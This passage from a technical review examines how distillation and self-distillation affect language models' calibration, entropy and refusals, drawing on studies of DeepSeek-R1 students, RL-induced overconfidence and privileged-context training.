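They explain the narrowing in the first experiment with a theorem. Let $\mathbb{E}[p_S]$ be the average distribution of students trained on different draws. Then

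$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}[p_S]\bigr)\le H(p_T)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p_S)\bigr]\le H(p_T)$$

This holds because the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the average entropy of its components. In the example, the pooled students have the teacher's entropy of 0.67 nats, while each student alone has zero.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the pooled students are no more spread out than the teacher. Cui and Pei tested this assumption using embedding variance as a proxy for entropy, and it held for at least 99.96% of questions at every teacher temperature from 0.5 to 2. It can fail for a student too small to tell contexts apart, since forward KL can make such a student less certain than its teacher.

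According to Cui and Pei, the theorem does not apply to the second experiment because the teacher's answers were fixed, so its entropy during training was effectively zero. But they measured the teacher's spread on newly sampled answers, not on the fixed ones. Each student saw one answer per question in both designs, so giving all students the same draw should not change how varied a typical student's answers are, though it does change how much students differ from each other. Differences in measurement may explain more of the conflict. One experiment used 1,000 answers on a single axis and showed results for one student, while the other averaged the variance of 20 answers over every dimension of the vectors.

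Neither experiment measures calibration. "The drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" may have similar vectors although only one is true, and the vectors for two phrasings of a correct answer may be less similar.

### Training on several answers

Sampling more answers per question should increase the variance within each student and reduce the variance between students. If a student memorises $k$ sampled answers and reproduces their proportions, its expected variance in the example is $0.24(1-1/k)$, and the variance between students is $0.24/k$. On average, a student trained on three answers has two thirds of the teacher's variance, and one trained on five has four fifths.

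Cui and Pei compared three ways of using several answers. The simplest trains on each answer separately. Averaging aims at the mean of the answers, which for numerical predictions cuts the variance of the target to $1/k$ of its original value. Variance weighting combines the teacher's estimate with the student's own and trusts the less variable one more. With $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ for their variances, the teacher's weight is

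$$w_T=\frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2+1/\sigma_S^2}$$

A teacher four times as variable as its student therefore gets a weight of 0.2.

In the table, similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the student's answer and the true answer. Spread is the average distance between ten answers from the same student. The last column, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the student's spread across questions that the teacher's spread accounts for.

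| Teacher answers per question | Method | Similarity to true answer | Student's spread | $R^2$ with teacher's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true answers only | – | 0.505 | 0.151 |
| 1 | single answer | 0.319 | 0.678 | 0.071 |
| 3 | separate answers | 0.346 | 0.663 | 0.109 |
| 3 | averaging | 0.352 | 0.655 | 0.118 |
| 3 | variance weighting | 0.353 | 0.658 | 0.129 |
| 5 | separate answers | 0.353 | 0.657 | 0.138 |
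| 5 | averaging | 0.365 | 0.641 | 0.144 |
| 5 | variance weighting | 0.365 | 0.644 | 0.152 |

Training on more answers per question brought students closer to the truth, but the spread of their distributions fell slightly. The variance between students in similarity to the true answer rose from 0.015 to 0.017. Both changes are the opposite of what we would expect from the memorisation example. Averaging and variance weighting are also odd choices for preserving uncertainty, because they remove differences between the teacher's answers as noise around one correct value, even when those differences reflect real uncertainty between A and B.

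The last column shows the clearest gain for uncertainty. Students trained on five answers with variance weighting varied on the same questions as the teacher more often than students trained on one answer. But this only brought $R^2$ back to the level of a student trained on the true answers without distillation.

### Why sampled answers can narrow a student

Training on sampled text minimises forward KL on average, so with unlimited samples it would not push the student's average entropy below the teacher's. In the example, the average loss is lowest when the student gives A a probability of 0.6. Any narrowing has to come from differences between the teacher's distribution and the text the student trains on.

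One difference is that the text is finite. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by the chance that two independent answers match, $C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2$. A higher value means less diversity, and the teacher in the example scores 0.52. If $p$ is the target distribution, $q$ the fitted model and $b=\mathbb{E}[q]-p$ its average error, then

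$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q)+\|b\|^2+2\,p^{\top}b$$

The first term is the variance between models trained on different samples, and it is never negative. Models that are right on average but differ from each other are therefore too narrow on average. The memorising students have $b=0$ and always give the same answer to a given question, so $C(q)=1$ and the whole gap of 0.48 comes from the first term. The last term can be negative, so a model that starts out very diffuse may still be too diverse after a little training.

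Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$, so it shrinks to zero as the model approaches its target. They tested this by fine-tuning four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on individual people's answers to three social surveys, which poses the same training problem as using a teacher model's sampled answers. After training on a small set of answers from one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's answers matched each other 2.2 times as often as people's did, although they had been about as diverse as people's before training. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. These conditions were favourable, because many people had answered each question and the researchers stopped training early.

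Repeated passes over the training data make memorisation more likely. If about 60% of the sampled answers to many similar questions are A and the rest are B, a student can learn that proportion in one pass. After several passes, it may memorise which answer came with each question. Its loss on the training text then drops towards zero, and its entropy there also falls.

Sampling the teacher at a low temperature sharpens the target distribution before training starts. If A and B are single tokens, a temperature of 0.6 raises A's share from 60% to 66%, and a temperature of 0.3 raises it to 79%. Drawing more samples does not correct this, because the student just learns the sharpened proportions more accurately.

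In the extreme case, the developer always uses the teacher's most likely answer. Cui and Pei did this with small classifiers. On Covertype, which asks for the type of forest at a location, a logistic regression student matched its teacher's accuracy of about 72%, but its mean entropy was 0.41 nats against the teacher's 0.80. With 10,000 test examples, this difference is over 100 standard errors. Cui and Pei do not count it as significant because the one-standard-deviation ranges around the two means overlap, but those standard deviations measure how much entropy varies between examples. The student's entropy was still higher on its wrong answers (0.49) than on its right ones (0.38), so it remained some indication of which answers were wrong.

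Raising the temperature above 1 is a poor remedy because it also adds answers to which the teacher assigns low probability. In the BioASQ experiments, raising it from 0.5 to 2 increased the student's spread only from 0.666 to 0.686 and lowered $R^2$ from 0.095 to 0.056. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that, even with a temperature schedule meant to cover more of the teacher's modes, the student still did not match the teacher's distribution over whole responses.

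Filtering out wrong answers changes the proportions more drastically. If A is correct, the student is trained only on A, however many answers the teacher wrote. The remaining text also looks the same whether the teacher was right on nearly every attempt or on one in ten. Filtering may make the student more accurate, but it removes evidence about which questions were hard.

Rare answers are the most likely to be missed by chance. An answer with probability 0.05 is missing from five samples 77% of the time. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that several models produced a narrower range of text after fine-tuning. They attribute this partly to neglect of rare patterns in the training data and partly to forgetting of earlier knowledge.

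### Evidence from larger models

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern test of the A-or-B example. They fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. One dataset showed each problem solved in only one style, while the other showed each problem solved in both. They then sampled 64 solutions to each new problem.

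When the training data had one solution style per problem, the models increasingly used only language or only code on each new problem as training went on. Accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right rose at first and then fell sharply. When the data had both styles per problem, the models kept using both, and that chance fell only slightly. The pattern held for models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Since the overall mix of styles was the same in both datasets, the narrowing came from how the styles were distributed across problems. The narrowing also appeared on problems the models had never seen, so it was more than memorisation of particular answers.

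Nguyen and colleagues also measured confidence directly, using a simpler task in which the model chose between two branches of a graph. The training solutions showed only the successful branch and gave no reason for the choice. Over 16 passes, the model's probability for its chosen branch rose sharply and was high for both right and wrong choices. When the researchers added a line to each solution explaining the choice, coverage across repeated attempts no longer fell. Overconfidence therefore depended on whether the solutions showed how to work out which branch was right.

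Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied a much larger case, in which Olmo 3 7B had trained on about 2.3 million reasoning solutions from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over 15 tasks, the distance between the Sentence-BERT vectors of its final answers was 62% lower than for the base model. Further training on text from a wider range of sources reduced the gap to 38%. These figures compare the student with the model before fine-tuning, not with its teachers, whose answers may already have been as similar as the student's.

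Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, but on one programming benchmark less than 10% did.

The narrowing can make sampling consistency less useful as a confidence score. On school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the fully trained model's by only 0.4. The trained model was already right 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement, but its samples were also nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the most common answer was less accurate than a single answer for every model tested, so the samples often agreed on a wrong answer.

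## The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and their stated confidence

The DeepSeek-R1 students are probably the best-known small models trained only on text sampled from a teacher. DeepSeek-R1 learned to write long step-by-step solutions through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek did not use RL on the students. It fine-tuned them on roughly 800,000 R1 samples, of which 600,000 were long reasoning traces and 200,000 were answers to other kinds of request.

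The traces contain many expressions of uncertainty. R1 writes "Wait, but..." when it rechecks a step, and its students learn to do the same. However, DeepSeek kept only traces that ended in the right answer, so the training text contains little evidence of which questions R1 tended to get wrong.

### Reasoning questions and factual questions

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured the students' verbalised confidence by asking for step-by-step reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They compared two students, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with the Qwen2.5 Instruct models of the same sizes, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions.

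Four of the benchmarks test reasoning: the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, 1,500 questions from the broader SuperGPQA, and logic puzzles from LiveBench. SimpleQA and FreshQA test factual knowledge. The table gives the 14B results, with the Instruct model first and the student second.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
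| AIME | 11.3 → 46.7 | 0.760 → 0.342 | 0.670 → 0.847 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 35.8 → 54.0 | 0.469 → 0.244 | 0.637 → 0.737 |
| SuperGPQA | 29.3 → 40.7 | 0.514 → 0.386 | 0.597 → 0.633 |
| LiveBench puzzles | 38.0 → 58.7 | 0.540 → 0.265 | 0.489 → 0.766 |
| SimpleQA | 6.0 → 5.7 | 0.625 → 0.719 | 0.622 → 0.613 |
| FreshQA | 38.3 → 32.2 | 0.436 → 0.523 | 0.726 → 0.754 |

On every reasoning benchmark, the student was more accurate and better calibrated than its Instruct counterpart, and its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. On the factual benchmarks, it was less accurate and worse calibrated, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well. The 32B student was also worse calibrated on factual questions, although it was slightly more accurate than its Instruct counterpart.

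### Where the gain on AIME comes from

Most of the improvement in ECE comes from higher accuracy. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE gives the highest mean confidence a model could have had. If the model is overconfident at every level, the sum is exactly its mean confidence. On AIME, the sum is about 0.87 for the Instruct model and 0.81 for the student. Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points while confidence fell by about 6, so roughly 85% of the drop in ECE came from getting more problems right. The same calculation gives 75% to 89% for the other three reasoning benchmarks.

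Stated confidence also depends heavily on how the model is asked for it. Zeng and colleagues tried having the models answer first and then rate their own solutions in a second round. This cut the 32B Instruct model's ECE on AIME from 0.752 to 0.289 and the student's from 0.240 to 0.193, narrowing the gap between them from 0.51 to 0.10. Every prompt also included a sample output with a confidence of 80%, close to the student's estimated average on three of the four reasoning benchmarks. The sample may have influenced the student's stated confidence, although the Instruct model's prompts included it too.

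The rise in AUROC is better evidence that confidence improved, because a model can get more answers right without its confidence becoming better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AIME figure is imprecise, since the 14B Instruct model was right on only about 34 of its 300 attempts (five per problem). But AUROC also rose from chance to 0.766 on the LiveBench puzzles, and the 32B student showed similar gains. The gain was smallest on SuperGPQA, the largest of the four tests. *Believe Your Model* (2026) reports AUROCs in a comparable range for an 8-billion-parameter R1 student, with 0.88 on AIME 2024 and 0.72 on GPQA-Diamond.

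The traces may explain why discrimination improved on reasoning tasks. On the science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. The student states its confidence after writing the trace, so that confidence can depend on how the attempt went. If two methods give different results for an algebra problem, the disagreement appears in the trace. A trace about who won a prize in 1930 usually contains no such check, because rereading a half-remembered name does not test whether it is correct.

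One reported measure seems to contradict the gain in discrimination. Zeng and colleagues also computed the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) for detecting wrong answers, which is roughly the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged over thresholds. On AIME it fell from 0.941 to 0.856 at 14B and from 0.959 to 0.753 at 32B. They suggest that the students' errors had become harder to separate by confidence.

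But a random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of wrong answers, and the students made far fewer errors. For the 14B models on AIME, this baseline was 0.887 for the Instruct model and 0.533 for the student. The Instruct model's AUPRC was 0.05 above its baseline, while the student's was 0.32 above its own. The students had the larger margin on all four reasoning benchmarks at both model sizes.

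### The lost refusals

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Zeng and colleagues counted the answers to SimpleQA and FreshQA that a grader marked as "not attempted", such as "I don't know". The last column shows results for distilled students that other developers trained further with RL.

| Size | Instruct model | R1 student | R1 student after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
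| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

The Instruct models' refusals were justified. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the 14B student was right 2.4% of the time and the 32B student 3.7%. At 32B, answering these questions instead of declining them added roughly 90 right answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones.

The students' stated confidence did not make up for the missing refusals. The 14B student's mean confidence was about 0.74 when it answered questions that the Instruct model had declined, and about 0.80 on questions both models had attempted, even though its accuracy on the declined questions was less than a quarter as high. It would have been hard to use a threshold on stated confidence to identify the likely errors that the refusals had flagged.

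The extra questions do not account for all of the student's worse calibration. On questions that both 14B models attempted, the student still had a higher ECE than the Instruct model (0.692 vs. 0.598) and lower accuracy (10.5% vs. 12.5%). The student was therefore about seven points more confident on the same questions. Its worse calibration doesn't depend on the prompt either. With the two-round prompt, the Instruct model's ECE on SimpleQA improved to 0.515, while the student's worsened slightly to 0.738.

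Distillation may not have caused the lost refusals. DeepSeek made the 14B and 32B students from Qwen's base models, not from the Instruct models in the table. Alibaba trained the Instruct models to behave as assistants, which may include declining, so the students might never have learned to decline.

Zeng and colleagues checked this with two reasoning models fine-tuned from Instruct models. OpenThinker2-32B left 43 questions unanswered, compared with 2,492 for the Instruct model of the same size. R1-Distill-Llama-70B left 78 unanswered, compared with 1,107 for the 70B Instruct model. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces can therefore remove refusals that a model already makes.

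The 14B student may seldom decline to answer because its training text nearly always ends in an answer. R1 seldom declined either, leaving 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. The student answered about as often as R1, but R1 answered 29.7% of SimpleQA correctly, about five times the student's rate.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions they should often decline to answer, and found that reasoning fine-tuning made abstention worse even as it raised accuracy. Larger models did not abstain more reliably, but a carefully written system prompt helped. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared R1 students of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with the matching Instruct models, and found that the students gave more false or wrongly judged answers on three benchmarks. It reports accuracy but not confidence.

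Later RL improved the students' stated confidence but did not bring back the refusals. The clearest case is Skywork-OR1-32B, the 32B student trained further on mathematics. On AIME, it had lower accuracy than the student (51.3% compared with 65.7%) but also lower ECE (0.183 compared with 0.240). Mean confidence must therefore have fallen, from about 0.90 to at most 0.70, and AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.928. On the factual benchmarks, it declined even fewer questions than the student.

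### Agreement between repeated answers

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used sampling consistency instead of stated confidence. They asked each model every question in TriviaQA ten times and took the most common answer as the model's. They also compared the students with base models, which avoids the objection about Instruct models.

| Starting model → student | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
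|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.112 | 0.127 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 0.110 | 0.183 | 60.6 | 62.3 |

The R1 student's calibration error rose by only 0.015, much less than its accuracy fell. If the models were overconfident throughout, agreement among the student's samples was about four points lower than among the base model's. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by less than two points, while agreement among its samples rose by about nine. These estimates are rough because the accuracy figures come from a separate evaluation rather than the majority vote.

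Yao and colleagues classify both the R1 student and the Qwen3 model as trained only by supervised fine-tuning. That is accurate for the R1 student, but Qwen3's training also includes an on-policy phase, so the larger loss of calibration can't be attributed to reasoning traces alone.

The smaller change could be an effect of the sampling settings. Yao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 models at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8, and R1 students at 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to the given value. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.75 and another 0.25. The Qwen2.5 settings cut off the second answer, so the samples agree every time. Under the R1 settings, the first answer comes up 86% of the time. For a closer pair, such as 0.6 and 0.4, the R1 settings produce slightly more agreement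 than the Qwen2.5 ones. The difference in ECE is only 0.015, so such effects could have created it or hidden a larger one.

Sampling consistency also misses errors that a model makes every time. Yao and colleagues had another model check the traces behind wrong answers for reasoning that kept returning to the same flawed idea, which can look like careful checking. It found this pattern in 17.9% of a 7B R1 student's wrong TriviaQA answers, compared with 5.8% for a larger model trained with both reasoning traces and RL.

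### Whether the hidden states lose uncertainty

Yao and colleagues also make the stronger claim that training only on traces, or only with RL, partly removes information about uncertainty from the model's hidden states. If so, no change in how we ask the model for its confidence could recover the lost information.

To test this, they trained a correctness probe on the hidden state at the last token of each TriviaQA question, holding out 20% of the questions for testing. The table compares the probe accuracies they reported with the same models' TriviaQA accuracies from the May 2025 version of the paper, all in percent.

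| Models | Probe, before | TriviaQA, before | Probe, after | TriviaQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-Z1-32B | 68.1 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 54.5 | 54.5 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9 | 45.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 63.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 |

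Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical, to the first decimal place, to the accuracy of the model being probed. The most likely explanation is that someone entered the models' accuracies in place of the probes'. A probe that always predicted "correct" would also score close to the model's accuracy, but nine exact matches would be very unlikely. The test set would contain only about 3,600 of the 17,944 questions, and the share of right answers in a sample of that size typically differs from the full set's by more than half a point.

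The figures would also make little sense as probe results. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would be right 84.5% of the time. If a trained probe had an accuracy of 15.5%, reversing its predictions would raise that to 84.5%. The table therefore does not establish that distillation removes uncertainty from hidden states. A proper test would report AUROC, which does not depend on how many questions the model gets right.

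Later work suggests that at least some of the information survives. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a probe to estimate uncertainty from the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, one of the models whose calibration Yao and colleagues found damaged, and then uses the probe's output as training labels. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) trains a linear probe on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions and uses it to detect unanswerable questions while a reasoning model is still working on them. Neither paper compares a student with the same model before distillation, so distillation could still have removed some of the information.

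### Overconfidence inherited from the teacher

A student can also become overconfident because its teacher was. RL gives teachers a reason to be overconfident even when they cannot tell which answer is right. Suppose the right answer to a group of similar-looking questions is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A model that answers A with probability $q$, and earns a reward of 1 for each right answer, has an expected reward of

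$$0.6\,q+0.4\,(1-q)=0.4+0.2\,q$$

The reward is highest at $q=1$, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. Ordinary training on the right answers would instead teach it to give A a probability of 0.6. A student trained on the RL teacher's text sees only A, and even a perfect copy of the teacher would be certain of an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *Know When You're Wrong*, and they tested it by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

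| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After RL | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly corrected the model's confidence, but it had an advantage because the training data covered the same seven benchmarks and included examples of the self-evaluation question. The evidence that RL makes confidence less reliable is weaker. ECE fell slightly after RL, by about as much as accuracy rose, and AUROC stayed the same. Xie and colleagues attribute the released model's overconfidence to earlier RL, but Alibaba lists the original Qwen3-4B among the models it trained by distillation, so the overconfidence may have come from a teacher. The cause remains uncertain because the Instruct version that Xie and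 colleagues tested may have been trained differently.

R1 is itself overconfident, so distillation could pass this on to smaller models. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested R1 and three other reasoning models and found that the models often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong. More reasoning made the models more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. R1's calibration improved when it checked its first solution for flaws in a second pass.

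In the results of Zeng and colleagues, the 14B student's stated confidence is close to R1's. Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, gives the student a mean confidence of about 0.81 on AIME, 0.78 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.79 on SuperGPQA, compared with 0.82, 0.77 and 0.76 for R1. R1 was 15 to 21 points more accurate on these benchmarks. This resembles the ShuffleNetV1 image student, which kept its teacher's confidence but not its accuracy. However, the Instruct model was at least as confident without any training on R1's text, so the similarity does not prove that the student copied R1's confidence. On SimpleQA, the student was more confident than R1, at about 0.78 compared with 0.62.

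The clearest evidence of inheritance comes from students trained directly on a teacher's probabilities or confidence scores. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answered algebra word problems with a mean confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 44.7%. A student trained on its output probabilities had a mean confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%, so it was still overconfident by 21 points. The teacher's hidden states contained better information, since a probe trained on them had a mean confidence of 52% and an accuracy of 50.3%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also finds that a student's confidence follows whatever labels it learned from. Students trained on the model's own stated confidence copied its overconfidence, including on questions outside the training domain.

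A teacher model can also score a student's wrong answers above its right ones. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) generated several solutions to each problem with Qwen3-1.7B and computed their reverse-KL loss against the teacher, Qwen3-32B. A wrong solution had a lower loss than a right one for 35% to 38% of mathematics problems and 66% of SuperGPQA problems. The loss is summed over the whole solution, so length may affect these comparisons. But the difference fits the other evidence that the teacher's signal was more helpful for mathematics than for questions that require specialist knowledge.

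None of these experiments compared a student trained on a teacher's text from before RL with one trained on its text from after RL, which would show how much of the overconfidence comes from RL. There is even less evidence for agents, which take many steps and use tools. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes calibration transfer to smaller student agents as largely untested. It predicts that a confidence estimator fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic for the student, because the student's small errors add up and lead it into situations the teacher would have avoided or handled.

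### Hesitant wording without lower confidence

A student can also copy the teacher's expressions of doubt without being less certain itself. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had a language model rate how decisive each step of a reasoning trace sounded, from 0 to 1. They compared this rating with several measures of the reasoning model's internal confidence. One of these, DeepConf, uses token probabilities and is high when the reasoning model concentrates probability on few tokens.

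The table shows the SuperGPQA results for two Instruct models, tested before and after other researchers fine-tuned them on two million R1 traces about mathematics and science.

| Model | Decisiveness | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.804 | 0.739 |
| after training on R1 traces | 0.463 | 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.959 | 0.909 |
| after training on R1 traces | 0.584 | 0.822 |

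Both models sounded far more hesitant after training. The Llama model's internal confidence rose slightly, and the Qwen model's fell much less than its decisiveness did. A second measure, based partly on hidden states, rose for both. The models' use of "wait" and "perhaps" was therefore not a reliable sign of low internal confidence.

A student can sound too sure compared with R1. Gani and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later student trained on traces from an updated R1. On SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it sounded more decisive than full R1 and had higher DeepConf scores, although it was less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 62.8% on AIME to 6.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the decisiveness of its wording fell only from 0.83 to 0.68 and its sampling consistency from 0.73 to 0.65.

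Gani and colleagues also compared this student with Qwen3-8B, which comes from the same base model, and attributed the differences to distillation. The R1 student sounded more decisive but had lower DeepConf scores, which brought its wording closer to its internal confidence. Alibaba also made Qwen3-8B by distillation, so the comparison is between two distillation methods. Training on sampled text alone left the model less certain of its tokens than training that also matched a teacher's logits.

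Small details of the training text can change how often a student expresses doubt. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a teacher corrected itself 0.28 times per response and its student 0.83 times. Some of the student's training traces had mentioned the correct diagnosis, with phrases such as "wait—the ground truth says X, but...". A student trained without those mentions corrected itself only 0.15 times per response, so how often the students hesitated seems to have depended largely on the mentions. All the models expressed more uncertainty when they were wrong, so their wording still gave some indication of whether an answer was correct.

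## Self-distillation from a teacher that has seen the answer

The teachers discussed so far were separate models, usually larger than their students. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees something helpful, such as a worked solution. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Researchers call the extra material privileged context because the deployed model will not have it.

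Self-distillation leaves a model the same size, but it matters for small models because developers can use it to improve one without running a larger teacher. They can also apply it to models produced by ordinary distillation, such as the DeepSeek-R1 students. Self-distillation also helps isolate a cause of bad calibration. The student and teacher start with the same weights, so an early mismatch between them can't come from the student's size.

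Two on-policy methods appear in several of the experiments. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) shows the teacher a correct demonstration from a dataset. Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) has the model answer each question several times, checks the answers automatically, and shows the teacher a correct one.

A team at Salesforce studied the effect on verbalised confidence in *The Illusion of Certainty*. The model states its confidence at the end of each response, and training treats that line like the rest of the text. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the privileged context and $y$ for the student's response, the loss is reverse KL summed over all positions:

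$$L=\mathbb{E}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

### Three arguments for overconfidence

Suppose the student solves a question 40% of the time, and the teacher, which is the same model given the solution, always solves it. A confidence of 1 is right for the teacher, but the student's should be 0.4. If the student copies the teacher's confidence, its expected Brier score on this question is 0.60, compared with 0.24 for a confidence of 0.4.

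The Salesforce team makes three formal arguments that training pushes students towards this mistake. Let $R$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write the success rates without and with the context as

$$\mu(X)=P(R=1\mid X),\qquad \mu_T(X,Z)=P(R=1\mid X,Z)$$

The information-gap argument is that if the context contains information about $R$, no function of the question alone can equal $\mu_T$. The best estimate in squared error is $\mu(X)$, which leaves an error of $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T\mid X)]$. For example, suppose the student gets a question right on 40% of attempts, and the context reveals whether each attempt is right. The teacher's confidence is then 1 on the correct attempts and 0 on the rest. The student does best by stating 0.4, which leaves an error of 0.24.

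The student cannot reproduce the teacher's confidence, but that doesn't mean it will be overconfident. A student that learned the teacher's average confidence would be perfectly calibrated. A teacher that always succeeds creates the opposite problem, because the student can easily match its confidence by always writing 1.0.

The optimism argument covers that teacher. Developers choose contexts that help, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student, and

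$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(X,Z)-\mu(X)\bigr]>0$$

In the example, the difference is 0.6. The proof assumes that the contexts raise the success rate on average, which is nearly the same as the conclusion. This assumption also conflicts with the information-gap proof, in which the teacher's average success rate equals the student's, so the two arguments must apply to different kinds of context. A biased target does not necessarily increase overconfidence. If training raises the student's success rate from 0.4 to 0.7 and its stated confidence from 0.9 to 1, its overconfidence falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

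The bias may also have a simpler source, which is that the teacher copies a number from its prompt. In the SDFT prompt for tool use, the demonstration shown to the teacher ends with a written confidence of 1.0, which the teacher can repeat without assessing anything. A teacher that compared a wrong answer with the solution should give that answer a low confidence.

The entropy-collapse argument concerns the whole response $A$:

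$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(A\mid X,Z)\bigr]=H(A\mid X)-I(A;Z\mid X)$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the context reduces uncertainty about the response. It is positive whenever the context affects what the model writes, so the teacher is less uncertain than the student on average. The Salesforce team argues that reverse KL then trains the student to be equally certain.

The size of this effect depends on the divergence. Suppose the student solves a problem by method A 75% of the time and by method B 25% of the time, and both are correct. After seeing a solution by method A, the teacher uses A 90% of the time. After seeing one by method B, it uses A 30% of the time. If the demonstrations come from the student's own answers, three quarters of them show method A, so the teacher uses A 75% of the time on average, the same as the student. The teacher's mean entropy is 0.40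 nats, compared with 0.56 for the student.

Forward KL favours the arithmetic mean, which exactly matches the distribution the student already had. Reverse KL favours the rescaled geometric mean, which gives method A a probability of 81% and has an entropy of 0.49 nats. With reverse KL, the student therefore becomes more certain, though not as certain as its teacher.

### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

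The Salesforce team tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on tool use, where the model must choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. They measured discrimination as the chance that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. This strict ranking score differs from AUROC only in that ties count as zero instead of half.

| Model and task | Training | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | ECE | Strict ranking |
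|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | none | 31.0 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| | SDFT | 49.1 | 0.972 | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| | SDPO | 80.6 | 0.935 | 0.157 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | none | 64.7 | 0.971 | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 67.6 | 0.996 | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| | SDPO | 66.2 | 0.973 | 0.298 | 0.504 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | none | 33.8 | 0.831 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| | SDFT | 45.2 | 0.882 | 0.429 | 0.397 |
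| | SDPO | 63.0 | 0.949 | 0.286 | 0.505 |
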